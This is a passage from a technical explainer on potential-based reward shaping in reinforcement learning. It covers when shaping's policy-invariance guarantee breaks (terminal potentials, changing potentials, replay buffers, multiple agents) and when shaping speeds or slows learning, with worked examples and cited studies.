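Wiewiora showed in 2003 that potential-based shaping has the same effect on Q-learning as changing the initial Q-values. He compared two learners that go through the same sequence of experiences. The first starts with some table of Q-values and receives the shaping reward in addition to the base reward. The second receives only the base reward, but starts with the same table with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s.

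Each Q-learning update is proportional to an error, the gap between the new target and the old estimate. If Q is the first learner's table, its error after moving from s to s′ is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

As long as the second learner's entries are higher by Φ, its error is

r + γ maxₐ′ [ Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′) ] − [ Q(s, a) + Φ(s) ]

Expanding the second line gives the first, so the two learners make the same update. Their tables still differ by exactly Φ afterward, so by induction every later update is the same too.

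In the chain, suppose both learners move each estimate halfway towards its new target, and the first learner's table starts at zero. When they go from the first state to the second, the first learner's error is −1 + 3 = 2, so it raises its estimate for the forward move from 0 to 1. The second learner has a base reward of −1 but already values the second state at 3, so it has the same error and also raises its estimate from 0 to 1. If they then step back, both errors are −3. The first learner lowers its estimate for that move from 0 to −1.5, and the second from 3 to 1.5.

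The two learners also behave alike if they choose actions by comparing the Q-values within a state, because Φ(s) shifts all of those values equally. This includes greedy, ε-greedy and Boltzmann action selection, but not rules that depend on the absolute size of the Q-values. Wiewiora states that the equivalence also holds for methods related to Q-learning, including versions that pass a reward back over many steps at once.

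On this view, a potential is the designer's prior belief about how much each state is worth. The learner starts from that belief and revises it with experience. Q-learning with enough exploration reaches the correct values from any starting table, which is another reason the potential can't change the final policy. The potential expresses no belief about actions, so if the original Q-values are all equal, a learner that enters a state for the first time has no preference among the actions there. It has to try an action before it can compare the next state's potential with what it expected.

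The equivalence also means that a bad potential harms learning as much as a bad initial guess of the values. Wiewiora cites earlier work on goal-reaching tasks. When the initial values are too low, the time to first reach the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If the values start too high and the task has no randomness, the time grows only polynomially, because the agent lowers its estimate of each place it tries and moves on to others. A potential that is too low in good states could therefore leave an agent searching for a very long time, even though the optimal policy hasn't changed.

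For tasks with a manageable number of states, Wiewiora recommends skipping the shaping reward and writing the potentials into the initial table. When states are continuous, as with a robot's joint angles, there is no table to fill in. He suggests that shaping may still be worthwhile there, because the designer can use any function of the state as a potential, including one that the agent's limited representation could not express.

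## Where the guarantee stops holding

The proof that potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policies assumes that each run either never ends or ends at potential 0, that the potential depends only on the state and never changes, and that only one agent is learning. Practical training often breaks these conditions, which can change the optimal policy. The theorem allows discounting, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged but can make it much harder to learn.

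### Episodes that stop at a non-zero potential

After N steps, shaping has added γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀) to the return. Every policy starts from the same state, but the agent's actions affect where the episode ends. If the last state has a non-zero potential, the agent receives a reward for stopping there.

Grześ (2017) gives a small case in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*. From a state with potential 0, an agent can step into either of two goals, and both end the episode. One has a base reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The other has a base reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. With shaping, they are worth:

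Goal with the base reward: 100 + 10γ

Goal without it: 1,000γ

The worthless goal wins whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, which covers almost any discount factor a designer would choose.

In his doctoral thesis, Grześ had suggested omitting the shaping reward on the final step. That only moves the problem back one step, because the total then depends on the potential of the second-to-last state. His 2017 fix keeps the final shaping reward but sets Φ(s_N) to 0 in it, which cancels whatever potential the agent had gained. The rule applies to each run separately, so a state has potential 0 when a run stops there but can keep its usual potential when the agent passes through.

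Time limits count as endings too. With γ = 0.99, a leftover potential of 100 adds about 37 to the return of a run cut off after 100 steps, but only 0.004 after 1,000 steps, so a designer who uses long episodes may never notice the error. Setting the final potential to zero is correct if the learner counts everything after the cut-off as zero. Some learners instead add their estimate of the last state's value, as if the run had continued. That estimate is already lower by Φ, so the potential should stay.

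Giving every ending the same non-zero potential is harmless without discounting, as it was in the four-state chain. With discounting, it rewards the agent for finishing early. Suppose γ = 0.9 and all endings have potential 100. An agent can stop after one step for a base reward of 0 or after two steps for a base reward of 5. Stopping late earns 4.5 more in discounted base reward, but shaping adds 90 to the early ending and only 81 to the late one, so the agent stops early.

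The repair can slow learning when successes are rare. If the base reward is 0 everywhere except at the goal, every failed run now has the same total return, −Φ(s₀), whether the agent stopped next to the goal or never left the start. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) therefore keeps non-zero potentials at the ends of episodes. It gives up the guarantee during this stage to speed up learning and relies on the rest of its procedure to recover the optimal policy.

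For some algorithms, setting the potential to 0 wherever a plan ends would remove the benefit of shaping. R-max learns a model of its environment and plans only as far as the first state it hasn't explored enough, which it assumes to be extremely valuable. Its plans end at these states, so giving them all potential 0 would leave exploration the same as without shaping. Grześ proved that R-max stays suitably optimistic if unexplored states have any non-negative potentials and only the known terminal states are set to 0.

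### Progress that earns a negative reward

With γ = 0.99, an agent that makes progress by moving from a potential of 100 to 101 receives a shaping reward of 0.99 × 101 − 100 = −0.01, a small penalty. An agent that stands still at a potential of −100 receives 0.99 × (−100) + 100 = +1 for doing nothing.

The best policy stays the same because discounting affects all the actions in a state equally. At potential 100, standing still earns −1 and moving up to 101 earns −0.01, a difference of 0.99. At −100, standing still earns 1 and moving up to −99 earns 1.99, which is the same difference.

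An untrained agent can't make this comparison because it hasn't tried the alternatives, so it compares the result of one action with its starting estimates for the others. If all estimates start at zero, a step from 100 to 101 lowers the estimate for that action to just below zero, and the agent tries something else next time. At −100, standing still raises the estimate for that action above zero, so the agent stands still again. It discovers the mistake only after many more updates.

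Müller and Kudenko (2025) analyse this first update in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. When all the estimates equal the same starting value Q₀, Q-learning raises its estimate for an action only if

training reward > (1 − γ)Q₀

All moves to a higher potential, and no others, should pass this test. Whether that happens depends on the base reward for each step and the starting estimates, as well as the potential.

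The agent's starting value estimates matter even with an ideal potential. Müller and Kudenko used the optimal value function as the potential in a 25-by-25 grid, so the best actions had a training reward of 0 and all others had less. Agents whose estimates all started at 1 or at −1 did not converge within 100,000 steps. An agent that starts at 1 finds every action worse than it estimated, so it has to try them all. If it starts at −1 instead, it can rate a poor action highly just because it tried that action first. Agents that started at 0 learned quickly, although their performance took longer to settle.

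A neural network's starting estimates are hard to set, so Müller and Kudenko shift the potential instead. Subtracting b/(1 − γ) from the potential of every nonterminal state adds b to the reward for each step between those states. With b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r, where r is the base reward for an ordinary step, the test becomes whether the original shaping reward is positive.

The shift does not help with small steps. A positive potential has to rise by more than (1 − γ)/γ of its current value, or about 1.01% at γ = 0.99, before the shaping reward is positive. A step from 100 to 101 is a rise of only 1%, so its shaping reward is slightly negative. Multiplying all potentials by ten does not change the sign, because the percentages stay the same. Müller and Kudenko therefore use potentials that grow exponentially, so that equal steps of progress raise the potential by equal percentages. If each step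 multiplies the potential by more than 1/γ, progress earns a positive shaping reward however large the potential already is.

The experiments used exponential potentials with different values of b. The grid agents used tables of Q-values. A neural network learned the other two tasks, Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) and Mountain Car (rocking a car back and forth to get it out of a valley).

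| Task | Base reward per step | What the potential measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, reward only at the goal | 0 | Closeness to the goal | For each of three starting values, only the predicted b converged |
| Grid, penalty for each step | −1 | Closeness to the goal | Only the predicted b helped, and some runs still failed |
| Cart Pole | +1 | How upright the pole was | b of 0 or less beat no shaping; positive b failed |
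| Mountain Car | −1 | Speed | Only b = 0 and b = 1 solved the task reliably; b = 1 did best |

The failed grid runs show a drawback of shifting the potentials. With γ = 0.95, Q₀ = 0 and a penalty of 1 per step, the predicted b is 1, which lowers every potential by 20 except those of the endings, which must stay at 0. Stepping from about −20 into any ending therefore earns about +20, even if the ending is only the time limit. Some agents kept returning to a place where an earlier episode had run out of time. With unlimited training they would eventually have found the goal, but within the training budget, runs either succeeded quickly or not at all.

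The network experiments match the analysis less closely. With starting estimates near zero, the predicted b is 1 for Mountain Car, and that value performed best. For Cart Pole the predicted b is −1, but any b of 0 or less worked about as well, probably because the agent could learn this simple task without shaping. The grid potential was also a perfect guide to the goal, so the grid results show how a good potential can fail but don't test how well shifting works with a poor one.

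### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to revise a potential as the agent explores. Suppose an undiscounted agent enters a state with potential 5, and the designer lowers that potential to 2 before the agent leaves. If the shaping reward then subtracts 2 on leaving instead of 5, the agent keeps 3 units of extra reward. If this happens repeatedly, the agent can accumulate shaping reward by going in circles.

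Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko solved this problem in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2012) by attaching a time to each potential:

F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s)

The potential subtracted when the agent leaves a state now equals the potential added when it entered, so the intermediate terms cancel again, leaving only −Φ₀(s₀) and a term for the end of the run. According to Bahrpeyma, the potentials must stay within fixed bounds, or the episode must end at a potential that the last action can't influence, normally 0. Both potentials must also be known when the agent takes the step.

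Bahrpeyma adds that if the potential changes on a fixed schedule, the guarantee applies to the original task with time added to the state. If the potential depends on the learner's own network or memory, the guarantee applies only to a much larger problem in which the network or memory is part of the state. In that case, it does not ensure that shaping preserves the best policy for the original task.

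Changing the potential also makes some of the agent's estimates out of date. If a state's potential rises by 10, the correct Q-value for every action there falls by 10. The agent corrects each estimate only when it tries the action, so until it has tried the others, a recently tried action can look worse than they do even when it isn't. Wiewiora's equivalence between shaping and a different starting table also stops holding, because no single starting table can match a series of potentials.

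### Advice about actions

A designer may know more about actions than about states, for instance that a car should brake before a bend. Eric Wiewiora, Garrison Cottrell and Charles Elkan extended potentials to pairs of a state and an action in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2003). Their *look-ahead advice* uses the action a′ that the agent takes next:

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

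As before, shaping lowers each learned Q-value by the potential. But the potential can now differ between actions in the same state, so shaping can change which action looks best. Suppose braking is worth 10 and accelerating 8, and the designer correctly gives braking a potential of 5 and accelerating 0. The learned Q-values are then 5 for braking and 8 for accelerating. If the agent picks the higher value, it accelerates into the bend, even though the potential correctly favored braking.

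The agent therefore has to add Φ(s, a) to each learned Q-value before comparing actions, which restores the 10 and the 8. Forbes and colleagues describe this correction as necessary for policy invariance. Adding the potential also lets the advice guide the agent early on. While all the learned values are still 0, the agent picks the action with the highest potential, and experience then corrects the advice where it is wrong. The correction is easy to make with Q-values, but an algorithm that adjusts a policy directly may have no Q-values to correct.

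*Look-back advice* avoids the correction by comparing the current action with the previous one:

F = Φ(s, a) − Φ(previous state, previous action) / γ

The shaping reward adds an action's potential immediately and subtracts it on the next step. After discounting, the two amounts cancel, so the advice does not change how the actions in a state compare. The last action needs separate treatment because no later step subtracts its potential. The shaping reward also depends on what the agent did one step earlier, so the same action in the same state can receive different rewards, which makes its value harder to estimate.

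### Turning any advice into a potential

Advice may also come as a plain reward, such as 1 for every move right or down. Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to convert any such reward into potential form in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (2015). Alongside its Q-values, the agent learns a second value function, Φ, whose reward is the advice with its sign reversed. Once Φ has settled, it satisfies

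Φ(s, a) = −advice + γΦ(s′, a′)

Rearranging this gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = advice, so the shaping reward equals the advice even though it has the form of a difference in potentials.

Since these potentials depend on actions, the agent should have to correct its Q-values before acting. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that the correction was only the initial potential, Φ₀, so if Φ started at zero, the agent could skip it and any advice would be safe.

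Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, showed in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) that the claim was wrong. The agent has to add the current potential, Φₜ, because the formula with Φ₀ holds only for the first state and action. Without that correction, an agent whose Φ has settled learns from the base reward plus the raw advice, which potentials were supposed to prevent.

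One test of the 2015 method used a 2-by-2 grid with γ = 0.3, a base reward of 1 for reaching the goal, and a bad adviser that gave a reward of 1 for every move away from the goal. This advice is harmful because an agent next to the goal gets 1 for finishing, but stepping away and back forever earns 1/(1 − 0.3²), or about 1.10, in advice. Averaged over 50 runs, agents using the 2015 method did not converge to the best policy, even with more exploration, while agents that added Φₜ did.

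The earlier experiments did not reveal this because they used only good advice. Behboudian and colleagues also found that the 2015 method sped up learning when the advice was good, in a 20-by-20 grid and in balancing a pole. But with the corrected method, an agent given good advice learned more slowly than one given no advice. Positive advice makes Φ increasingly negative during training. The agent earned its shaping rewards under earlier, less negative values, so adding the latest value overcorrects and discourages the recommended actions.

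Their alternative, *policy invariant explicit shaping* (PIES), leaves the reward alone. The agent learns Q from the base reward and Φ from the advice, and chooses the action with the highest

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

The minus sign is there because Φ sums the negated advice. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by a fixed amount after each episode until it reaches 0. From then on, the agent acts on the base reward alone, so even bad advice can't change the policy it eventually learns. Strictly speaking, PIES guides actions rather than shaping rewards.

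PIES found the best policy with the bad adviser. With good advice, it learned faster than an unadvised agent in the larger grid and in pole balancing, though the gain on the 2-by-2 grid was small. These results depended partly on how fast the advice faded. On the small grid, Behboudian and colleagues used the best-performing setting for each adviser, fading the bad advice over 5 episodes and the good advice over 50. A designer who doesn't know how good the advice is can't make that choice in advance. Bad advice does harm for longer if it fades slowly, and good advice helps less if it fades quickly, though the eventual policy is safe either way.

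### Several agents

When several agents learn together, the best policy for each depends on what the others do. The guarantee therefore concerns *Nash equilibria*, combinations of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2011 that potential-based shaping preserves the set of equilibria when all agents share one potential. Xiaosong Lu, Howard Schwartz and Sidney Givigi independently proved the same that year while allowing each agent to have its own potential.

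Preserving the set of equilibria doesn't determine which one the agents will reach. Grześ discusses a coordination game in which the first agent chooses between a safe branch, where both agents receive 9, and a risky one, where they receive 10 if their actions match and −10 if they don't. The game has one equilibrium in which both agents receive 10 and another in which both receive 9. While the second agent still acts at random, the risky branch averages 0, so the first agent tends to learn to avoid it. Shaping with a potential keeps both equilibria, but it can affect which one the agents learn. A potential that favours the risky branch may keep them there long enough to learn to match, while one that favours the safe branch may make them settle for 9 before they have learned to.

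Non-zero potentials at the end of an episode can also change a game's equilibria. Grześ stops the game after two moves and gives a large potential to the state where the agents fail to match. Without discounting, any potential above 20 makes failing to match better than receiving 10, so shaping creates a new equilibrium in which both agents get a base reward of −10.

A potential also doesn't show which agent earned a shared reward. *Difference rewards* address this by giving each agent the team's score minus an estimate of the score without that agent's contribution. Bahrpeyma reports that Devlin and colleagues combined difference rewards with potentials in 2014 and found that this could speed up learning without changing the equilibria. Bahrpeyma also warns that other rewards tailored to individual agents may encourage some agents to leave the work to others.

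### Replayed rewards, learned critics and normalisation

The theorems describe the task an agent faces, not the software that trains it. Bahrpeyma identifies several common features of deep reinforcement learning that can make training differ from what the theorems describe. The first is the *replay buffer*, a store of past steps that the agent reuses many times. If the potential changes during training, the buffer fills up with shaping rewards calculated from old potentials.

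Suppose a stored step went from a potential of 2 to one of 5, and the designer has since raised these potentials to 4 and 6. Without discounting, the program can treat the step in three ways:

| Treatment | Shaping reward | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old potentials | 5 − 2 = 3 | Correct for the original run, but the agent learns from a mixture of old and new potentials |
| Recalculate both | 6 − 4 = 2 | Correct for the current potential, until the next change |
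| Recalculate only the arrival | 6 − 2 = 4 | Matches neither, and the terms no longer cancel |

Only the last treatment breaks the potential form outright, but under the other two the agent still has to learn from a changing target. Bahrpeyma suggests holding the potential fixed for a period, then emptying or reweighting the replay buffer before changing the potential. This wastes some experience, and he found no controlled study comparing the options. Algorithms that learn only from fresh experience avoid the problem with stored experience, but their target still changes whenever the potential does.

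The learning target is especially hard to keep fixed when the potential comes from the *critic*, the network that estimates values. The critic learns from its own estimates of later states, which is called bootstrapping. If those estimates also set the shaping reward, an error in the critic changes the reward it learns from. Researchers have analysed this loop when values are stored in a table, but Bahrpeyma notes that the usual theory does not cover its combination with neural networks, bootstrapping and replayed data.

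Many programs also normalise rewards, for example by dividing them by a running estimate of their spread. While that estimate is still changing, the shaping rewards may not cancel. If the estimate doubles from 1 to 2 between two steps, the agent could gain 3 for moving to a state with higher potential but lose only 1.5 for moving back, so it ends up with a net reward of 1.5 for returning to where it started. Subtracting a running average is also risky, because it changes the reward at every step by roughly the same amount and so can favour longer or shorter episodes.

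Clipping rewards to the range from −1 to 1 permanently distorts the agent's incentives. In the repaired four-state chain, a forward move earns 2, a backward move −4 and the final move 91. After clipping, these become 1, −1 and 1. The rewards for a round trip then sum to 0 instead of −2, so without discounting the agent has no reason to avoid detours. Bahrpeyma recommends tracking the base and shaping rewards separately and, where appropriate, normalising them separately.

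## When shaping speeds learning and when it slows it

Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but it may speed up learning, slow it down or have no effect on its speed. According to Bahrpeyma, the invariance results show that shaping is safe but not that it helps. The theory of how shaping helps is less complete, and much of it concerns algorithms that few people use in practice.

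### The ideal potential

In the four-state chain, suppose the designer sets each state's potential to its optimal value. The potentials are then 97, 98, 99 and 100, with 0 at the goal. Without discounting, the training rewards around the second state are:

Forward to the second state: −1 + 98 − 97 = 0

Back to the first: −1 + 97 − 98 = −2

The other moves between states work out the same way, and the move into the goal earns 100 + 0 − 100 = 0. An agent whose estimates all start at zero learns not to step back from a state after doing so once, even if it hasn't yet reached the goal.

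Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning*, proved that in every task, setting the potential Φ to the optimal value function V makes the average training reward for an action equal to its advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s). The advantage is zero for the best actions and negative for all others, so the agent can judge an action without considering later rewards. In a task with randomness, the agent may need to try an action several times, because the rule holds only on average. Even this potential did not help Müller and Kudenko's agents when their starting estimates were badly chosen.

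A designer who knew the optimal values would have little need for a learning agent. Laud (2004), in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that the best policy can be computed directly from these values and the transition probabilities. But a potential can be far from the optimal values and still favor the right actions. The chain's earlier potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 also made every forward move immediately better than a backward one.

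### How long the agent waits for reliable feedback

Laud and DeJong explained the benefit of shaping through the *reward horizon*, the number of decisions an agent has to make before the feedback is reliable. A task has a reward horizon of H if the best H-step plan from a state starts with the best first action for the whole task. The best plan must also be better than the next-best plan by enough, relative to the noise in the rewards, for the agent to tell them apart with a reasonable number of samples.

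Without shaping, the four-state chain has a reward horizon of four, because every three-step plan from the first state returns −3 and only a four-step plan can reach the goal. The corridor with twenty junctions has a reward horizon of 20. Shaping with a suitable potential reduces both horizons to one.

The definition covers only the states in the *critical region*, those the agent may visit if it follows the best policy from the start. Laud's example is a tennis player, who can play well without practising how to return a smash while facing backwards. If a task has no randomness, the critical region is the best route.

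Laud and DeJong built a simple algorithm around this idea. When the agent enters an unfamiliar state, it tries every H-step plan from there often enough to identify the best one. It then marks the state as known and, whenever it returns, takes the first action of that plan. This leads the agent along a good route to the next unfamiliar state, where it repeats the process. The algorithm stops after enough consecutive episodes in which the agent meets only known states.

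With two actions and no randomness, there are 2ᴴ plans to compare at each state, where H is the horizon. That is 1,048,576 plans for a horizon of 20 but only two for a horizon of one, so shaping can greatly reduce the work by shortening the horizon. The total work grows exponentially with the horizon but less than quadratically with the size of the critical region. It doesn't depend on the total number of states, because the agent never needs to visit states far from the good route.

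Learning time grows exponentially partly because the algorithm tests each plan separately. In an open grid, an agent with four possible moves has over a million ten-step plans, but they can reach only 221 squares. Laud notes that an algorithm that learned about squares instead of plans could avoid the exponential growth in such tasks, although a long horizon would still slow it down.

A shaping reward has to shorten the horizon, or the wait for feedback, and also favour actions that are good under the base reward. Laud points out that a designer could pick any action at random and give it a huge reward. The feedback would be immediate, but the agent would quickly learn the wrong policy.

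### The same advice, given later

Laud and DeJong tested whether the delay matters for an ordinary algorithm by using Q-learning to teach a simulated two-legged machine to walk as far as possible in about 30 actions. They took a shaping reward that already worked well and changed how often the agent received it. In some runs, the agent received it after every action, and in others it received the average over each block of 5 or 15 actions when the block ended.

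| Shaping reward | Episodes before the walker averaged 11 metres |
|---|---|
| After every action | 1,400 |
| Every 5 actions | 2,700 |
| Every 15 actions | 4,500 |
| None | 7,000 |

The advice came from the same function each time, so the differences show the harm from delay. However, averaging also makes the advice less precise, because a good action and a bad one in the same interval get the same score.

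Laud later varied the horizon, H, from 1 to 198 moves in a 100-by-100 grid. He built the potentials from the optimal values, arranged so that the agent got useful feedback only after H moves. Learning generally took longer as H increased, and at 198 the shaped agents learned at almost the same rate as unshaped ones. The trend flattened at about 100 moves, where some learning curves crossed. Laud attributes this to the shape of the grid, which increased the reward for crossing from one region to the next.

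In another experiment on the same grid, he used the optimal values themselves as the potential and started the agents with random estimates between −75 and 75. After two million actions, their routes were within a few hundred steps of the optimum. At that point, agents without shaping still needed more than 5,000 steps to reach the goal, and they took about 19 million actions to get below 5,000.

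Rougher potentials helped too. Laud created subgoals by giving high potentials to some of the squares along the left and top walls, where one of the shortest routes to the goal runs. Agents learned faster with these subgoals than without them, and faster still when the subgoals were closer together. With a subgoal every four squares, however, performance later fell slightly. Laud suggests that the subgoals on the left wall may have drawn agents back when they should have moved on.

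### Ruling out places to explore

*Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) studies how a rough value function can help an agent that explores systematically. It starts from UCBVI, an algorithm that adds a bonus to actions it has seldom tried. The bonus shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has tried the action in that state. UCBVI will eventually find the best policy, but it may explore the whole environment along the way.

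UCBVI-Shaped uses an approximate value function, Ṽ, in two ways. It scales the exploration bonus to Ṽ instead of to the largest possible return, so the bonus becomes negligible sooner. It also caps the estimated value of each state at βṼ, where β is a safety factor of at least 1.

Suppose the agent starts in the middle of a maze, and the best route, through the right wing, is worth 8. If Ṽ is 3 at the entrance to the left wing and β is 2, the cap there is 6. The agent's estimate for the right wing stays at 8 or more, because the algorithm is designed to overestimate. Once the bonus for going left has shrunk below 2, the agent stops going left, no matter how many rooms there are still unseen. With β = 3, the cap would be 9, which is too high to rule out the left wing.

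The guarantee requires every state's optimal value to be at most βṼ. If the cap were 6 somewhere on the best route, the agent could rule out that route by mistake. A larger β makes this less likely but lets the agent rule out fewer places.

Gupta and colleagues measure the cost of learning as *regret*, the total reward the agent loses by not following the best policy from the start. Apart from logarithmic factors, the main term in their bound is

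L × β × Ṽmax × √(S × A × T)

where L is the length of an episode, Ṽmax is the highest value of Ṽ, A is the number of actions and T is the number of episodes. S counts only the states that the agent can't rule out, whereas the usual bound counts all of them. A second term depends on the boundary of the excluded region and grows only logarithmically with T.

In simulations, UCBVI-Shaped did best in all three test mazes. The cap generally helped more than the scaled bonus. The benefit of shaping was much smaller in a single corridor than in one where the agent started in the middle and could rule out half the maze. Setting β to 1.2 or 1.5 gave similar results, but very large values made learning worse. Inaccurate value estimates did the most harm in the corridors, where few routes led to the goal. In an open grid, they did little harm unless they were very poor.

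Gupta and colleagues made Ṽ by multiplying the true optimal values by random factors within a range set by β. The errors were therefore limited and random, whereas a designer's errors may all steer the agent towards the same wrong place. Their method also uses Ṽ to adjust bonuses and caps, while ordinary shaping adds a fixed F to the base reward, so the bound does not show that Q-learning would benefit equally from the same Ṽ.

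### Planning less far ahead

An agent with an ideal potential could choose well by looking only one step ahead, but a standard algorithm will still try to work out the long-term consequences of each action. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, therefore shorten the agent's planning horizon as well as changing its reward. Their method, HuRL, takes a guess h(s) at the value of each state and trains the agent on

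reward: r + (1 − λ)γh(s′)

discount factor: λγ

Setting λ = 1 gives the original task, while at λ = 0 the agent considers only its next reward and the guessed value of the state it enters. Intermediate settings combine the guess with what the agent learns from experience. If γ = 0.99, for example, setting λ to 0.95 reduces the discount factor to about 0.94 and shortens the agent's effective horizon from 100 steps to about 17.

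Shorter tasks take fewer samples to learn, but a wrong guess can make a different policy optimal. Cheng and colleagues split the agent's shortfall into two parts. *Regret* comes from not fully solving the shortened task, and *bias* comes from solving that task instead of the original. Lowering λ makes regret easier to reduce but can increase bias. HuRL therefore raises λ towards 1 during training, so the guess matters less as the agent gains experience.

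If the guess is exactly right, there is no bias at any λ. Adding the same constant to every guess makes no difference either. If the guesses are otherwise wrong by up to ε, the bias is at most

ε × (1 − λγ)² / (1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.99, this worst-case limit is about 35ε at λ = 0.95 and 10,000ε at λ = 0. Even so, these values show why it is risky to rely entirely on a slightly inaccurate guess.

On a ten-state chain, Cheng and colleagues compared two guesses, the values of a random policy and those of a short-sighted policy. From the starting state, the random policy earned even less than the short-sighted one. But its values rose and fell along the chain with the optimal values, so HuRL found the best policy with λ at 0.5 or below, whereas it failed at λ = 0.5 with the short-sighted policy's values.

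Overestimates are especially harmful, because the agent can seek out a state that h overvalues. Cheng and colleagues call a guess *improvable* if, in every state,

maxₐ E[ r + γh(s′) ] ≥ h(s)

In other words, looking one step ahead never shows that the guess was too high. They proved that guesses of this kind cause much less bias. Gupta and colleagues instead need βṼ never to be too low, because they use their values to decide which states to exclude.

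### A potential that points into a dead end

Suppose a robot at a fork can go left or right. The left path leads towards the charger but ends at a wall, where the episode stops with a reward of 0. The right path first leads away from the charger and then reaches it, for a reward of 10. Rewards are not discounted. The designer bases the potential on straight-line distance to the charger, giving 0 to the fork, 8 to the left path and −2 to the right path. Both endings have potential 0.

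| | First step | Second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 8 | −8 | 0 |
| Right | −2 | 10 + 2 = 12 | 10 |

The totals are the same as without shaping, so right is still the best choice. But the first reward is 10 higher for left, so one-step Q-learning takes many episodes to learn that right is better.

Say the robot's estimates start at zero and each one moves a tenth of the way towards its target after each step. After the first trip left, the estimate for turning left is 0.8. It keeps rising for nine trips, to about 3.1, even though the rewards on each trip add up to zero. It then falls towards zero but never below it. The estimate for turning right is negative after the first trip and becomes positive only on the fifth.

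The robot therefore keeps choosing left and goes right almost only by chance. If it picks a direction at random one time in ten, it goes right about once in 20 episodes and takes about 90 episodes on average to start preferring right. Without shaping, it would choose at random until it had gone right twice, which takes four episodes on average. With the optimal values as the potential, one trip left would be enough to discourage it from going left.

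HuRL would also mislead the robot if it used these potentials as its guess. Turning left would be worth 8(1 − λ) and turning right 12λ − 2, so turning left would be the best policy whenever λ was below 0.5. Potential-based shaping slows the robot's learning but never makes left the better choice. These potentials fail the test for an improvable guess, because the left path has a guessed value of 8 but leads only to an ending worth 0.

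A potential can be wrong in some states and still help. Speed was a useful potential in Müller and Kudenko's Mountain Car task, although the car has to slow down each time it changes direction.

### Shaping that did not help

Cheng and colleagues also compared HuRL with potential-based shaping on simulated robots. Both methods used soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous control. One task was to reach a target, with a reward of 0 at the target and −1 everywhere else. For this task, they based the guess mainly on distance to the target. HuRL learned the task quickly, while SAC struggled both with and without potential-based shaping.

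In four other tasks, with more frequent rewards, HuRL used a guess learned from earlier runs. It generally learned faster than SAC alone, though it gained little on a running robot and may have converged to a worse policy on a swimming one. Overall, adding potential-based shaping made SAC perform worse than the original reward did.

Cheng and colleagues give two reasons for the poor results with potential-based shaping. Shaping changed the scale of the rewards and values, to which SAC is sensitive, and SAC still planned as far ahead as before. The comparison may also have favoured HuRL. Cheng and colleagues tuned SAC's learning rates and discount factor for each task, then tuned HuRL's schedule for λ. They do not describe separate tuning for potential-based shaping, which might have done better with its own settings. The results still show that adding a potential to a well-tuned algorithm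 can make it worse.

The benefit of shaping also depends on how the agent explores. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) cites a 2022 finding by Dann and colleagues that potential-based shaping has no direct effect on learning efficiency for agents that usually take the action they rate highest but sometimes act at random. The effect depends instead on how optimistic the agent's starting estimates are compared with the potential, so the same potential can speed learning for one agent and slow it for another.

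Added rewards that aren't potential-based may only make the agent learn the wrong policy faster. Gupta and colleagues remark that practitioners rarely use potential-based shaping and mostly design rewards by hand, which may change the best policy. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) examines rewards written by language models for sparse-reward tasks. These rewards aren't potential-based and may include terms such as penalties for stagnation. Even a one-off bonus for reaching a milestone can change which route the agent prefers.

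## Where shaping signals come from

A shaping reward must supply knowledge that the base reward leaves out. Designers get it from maps and distances, from people who demonstrate or judge the task, from records of where the agent has been and, more recently, from language and vision models. Mistakes in this knowledge can change the best policy if the designer adds it as a plain bonus, but they can only slow learning if the designer turns it into a potential and the guarantee that shaping preserves the best policy holds.

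### Distances and subgoals

Distance is usually the easiest shaping signal to obtain, because the designer needs only the positions of the agent and the goal. The negative of the distance between them can serve as the potential. This potential misleads the agent when an obstacle forces a detour, as happened to the robot at the fork. *Mapping Instructions and Visual Observations to Actions with Reinforcement Learning* (2017) addresses this problem with two shaping terms. One rewards the agent for getting closer to the goal, and the other uses look-back advice from human demonstrations, which can show the way around an obstacle.

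For subgoals, the designer has to know a few places the agent should pass through, but not the route between them. Ng and colleagues' flag task was of this kind, and its state included the number of flags collected. Often the state has no such record. A robot's position, for example, doesn't show whether it has already been through a certain doorway. Okudo and Yamada (2021), in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore let the potential depend on the history h of visited states:

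Φ(h) = η × c(h)

Here c(h) is the number of subgoals the agent has reached so far, in order, and η is a constant the designer chooses. The agent gets a reward the first time it reaches each subgoal and can't earn it again by going back. The best policy stays the same because the history is already fixed when the agent chooses its next action, so shaping lowers the Q-values of all its actions equally.

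The proof assumes that episodes never end, and the published algorithm doesn't reset the potential to 0 when one does. In the two navigation tasks that Okudo and Yamada tested, the leftover potential was at most 2% of the reward for reaching the goal, so it probably did little harm.

Ten people each chose two subgoals for each of two navigation tasks. In one task the agent moves through a grid of four connected rooms, and in the other it pushes a ball through a maze. For a third task, in which a robot arm moves a box, five people without a computing background described in words how they would teach the task. All five gave the same two subgoals: move the arm to where it can grasp the box, then grasp it.

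Okudo and Yamada compared these subgoals with random subgoals, no shaping, and a simpler potential that is η at a subgoal and 0 elsewhere. The table gives the average training time to reach a set standard, measured in episodes for the first two tasks and in epochs (longer training periods) for the arm.

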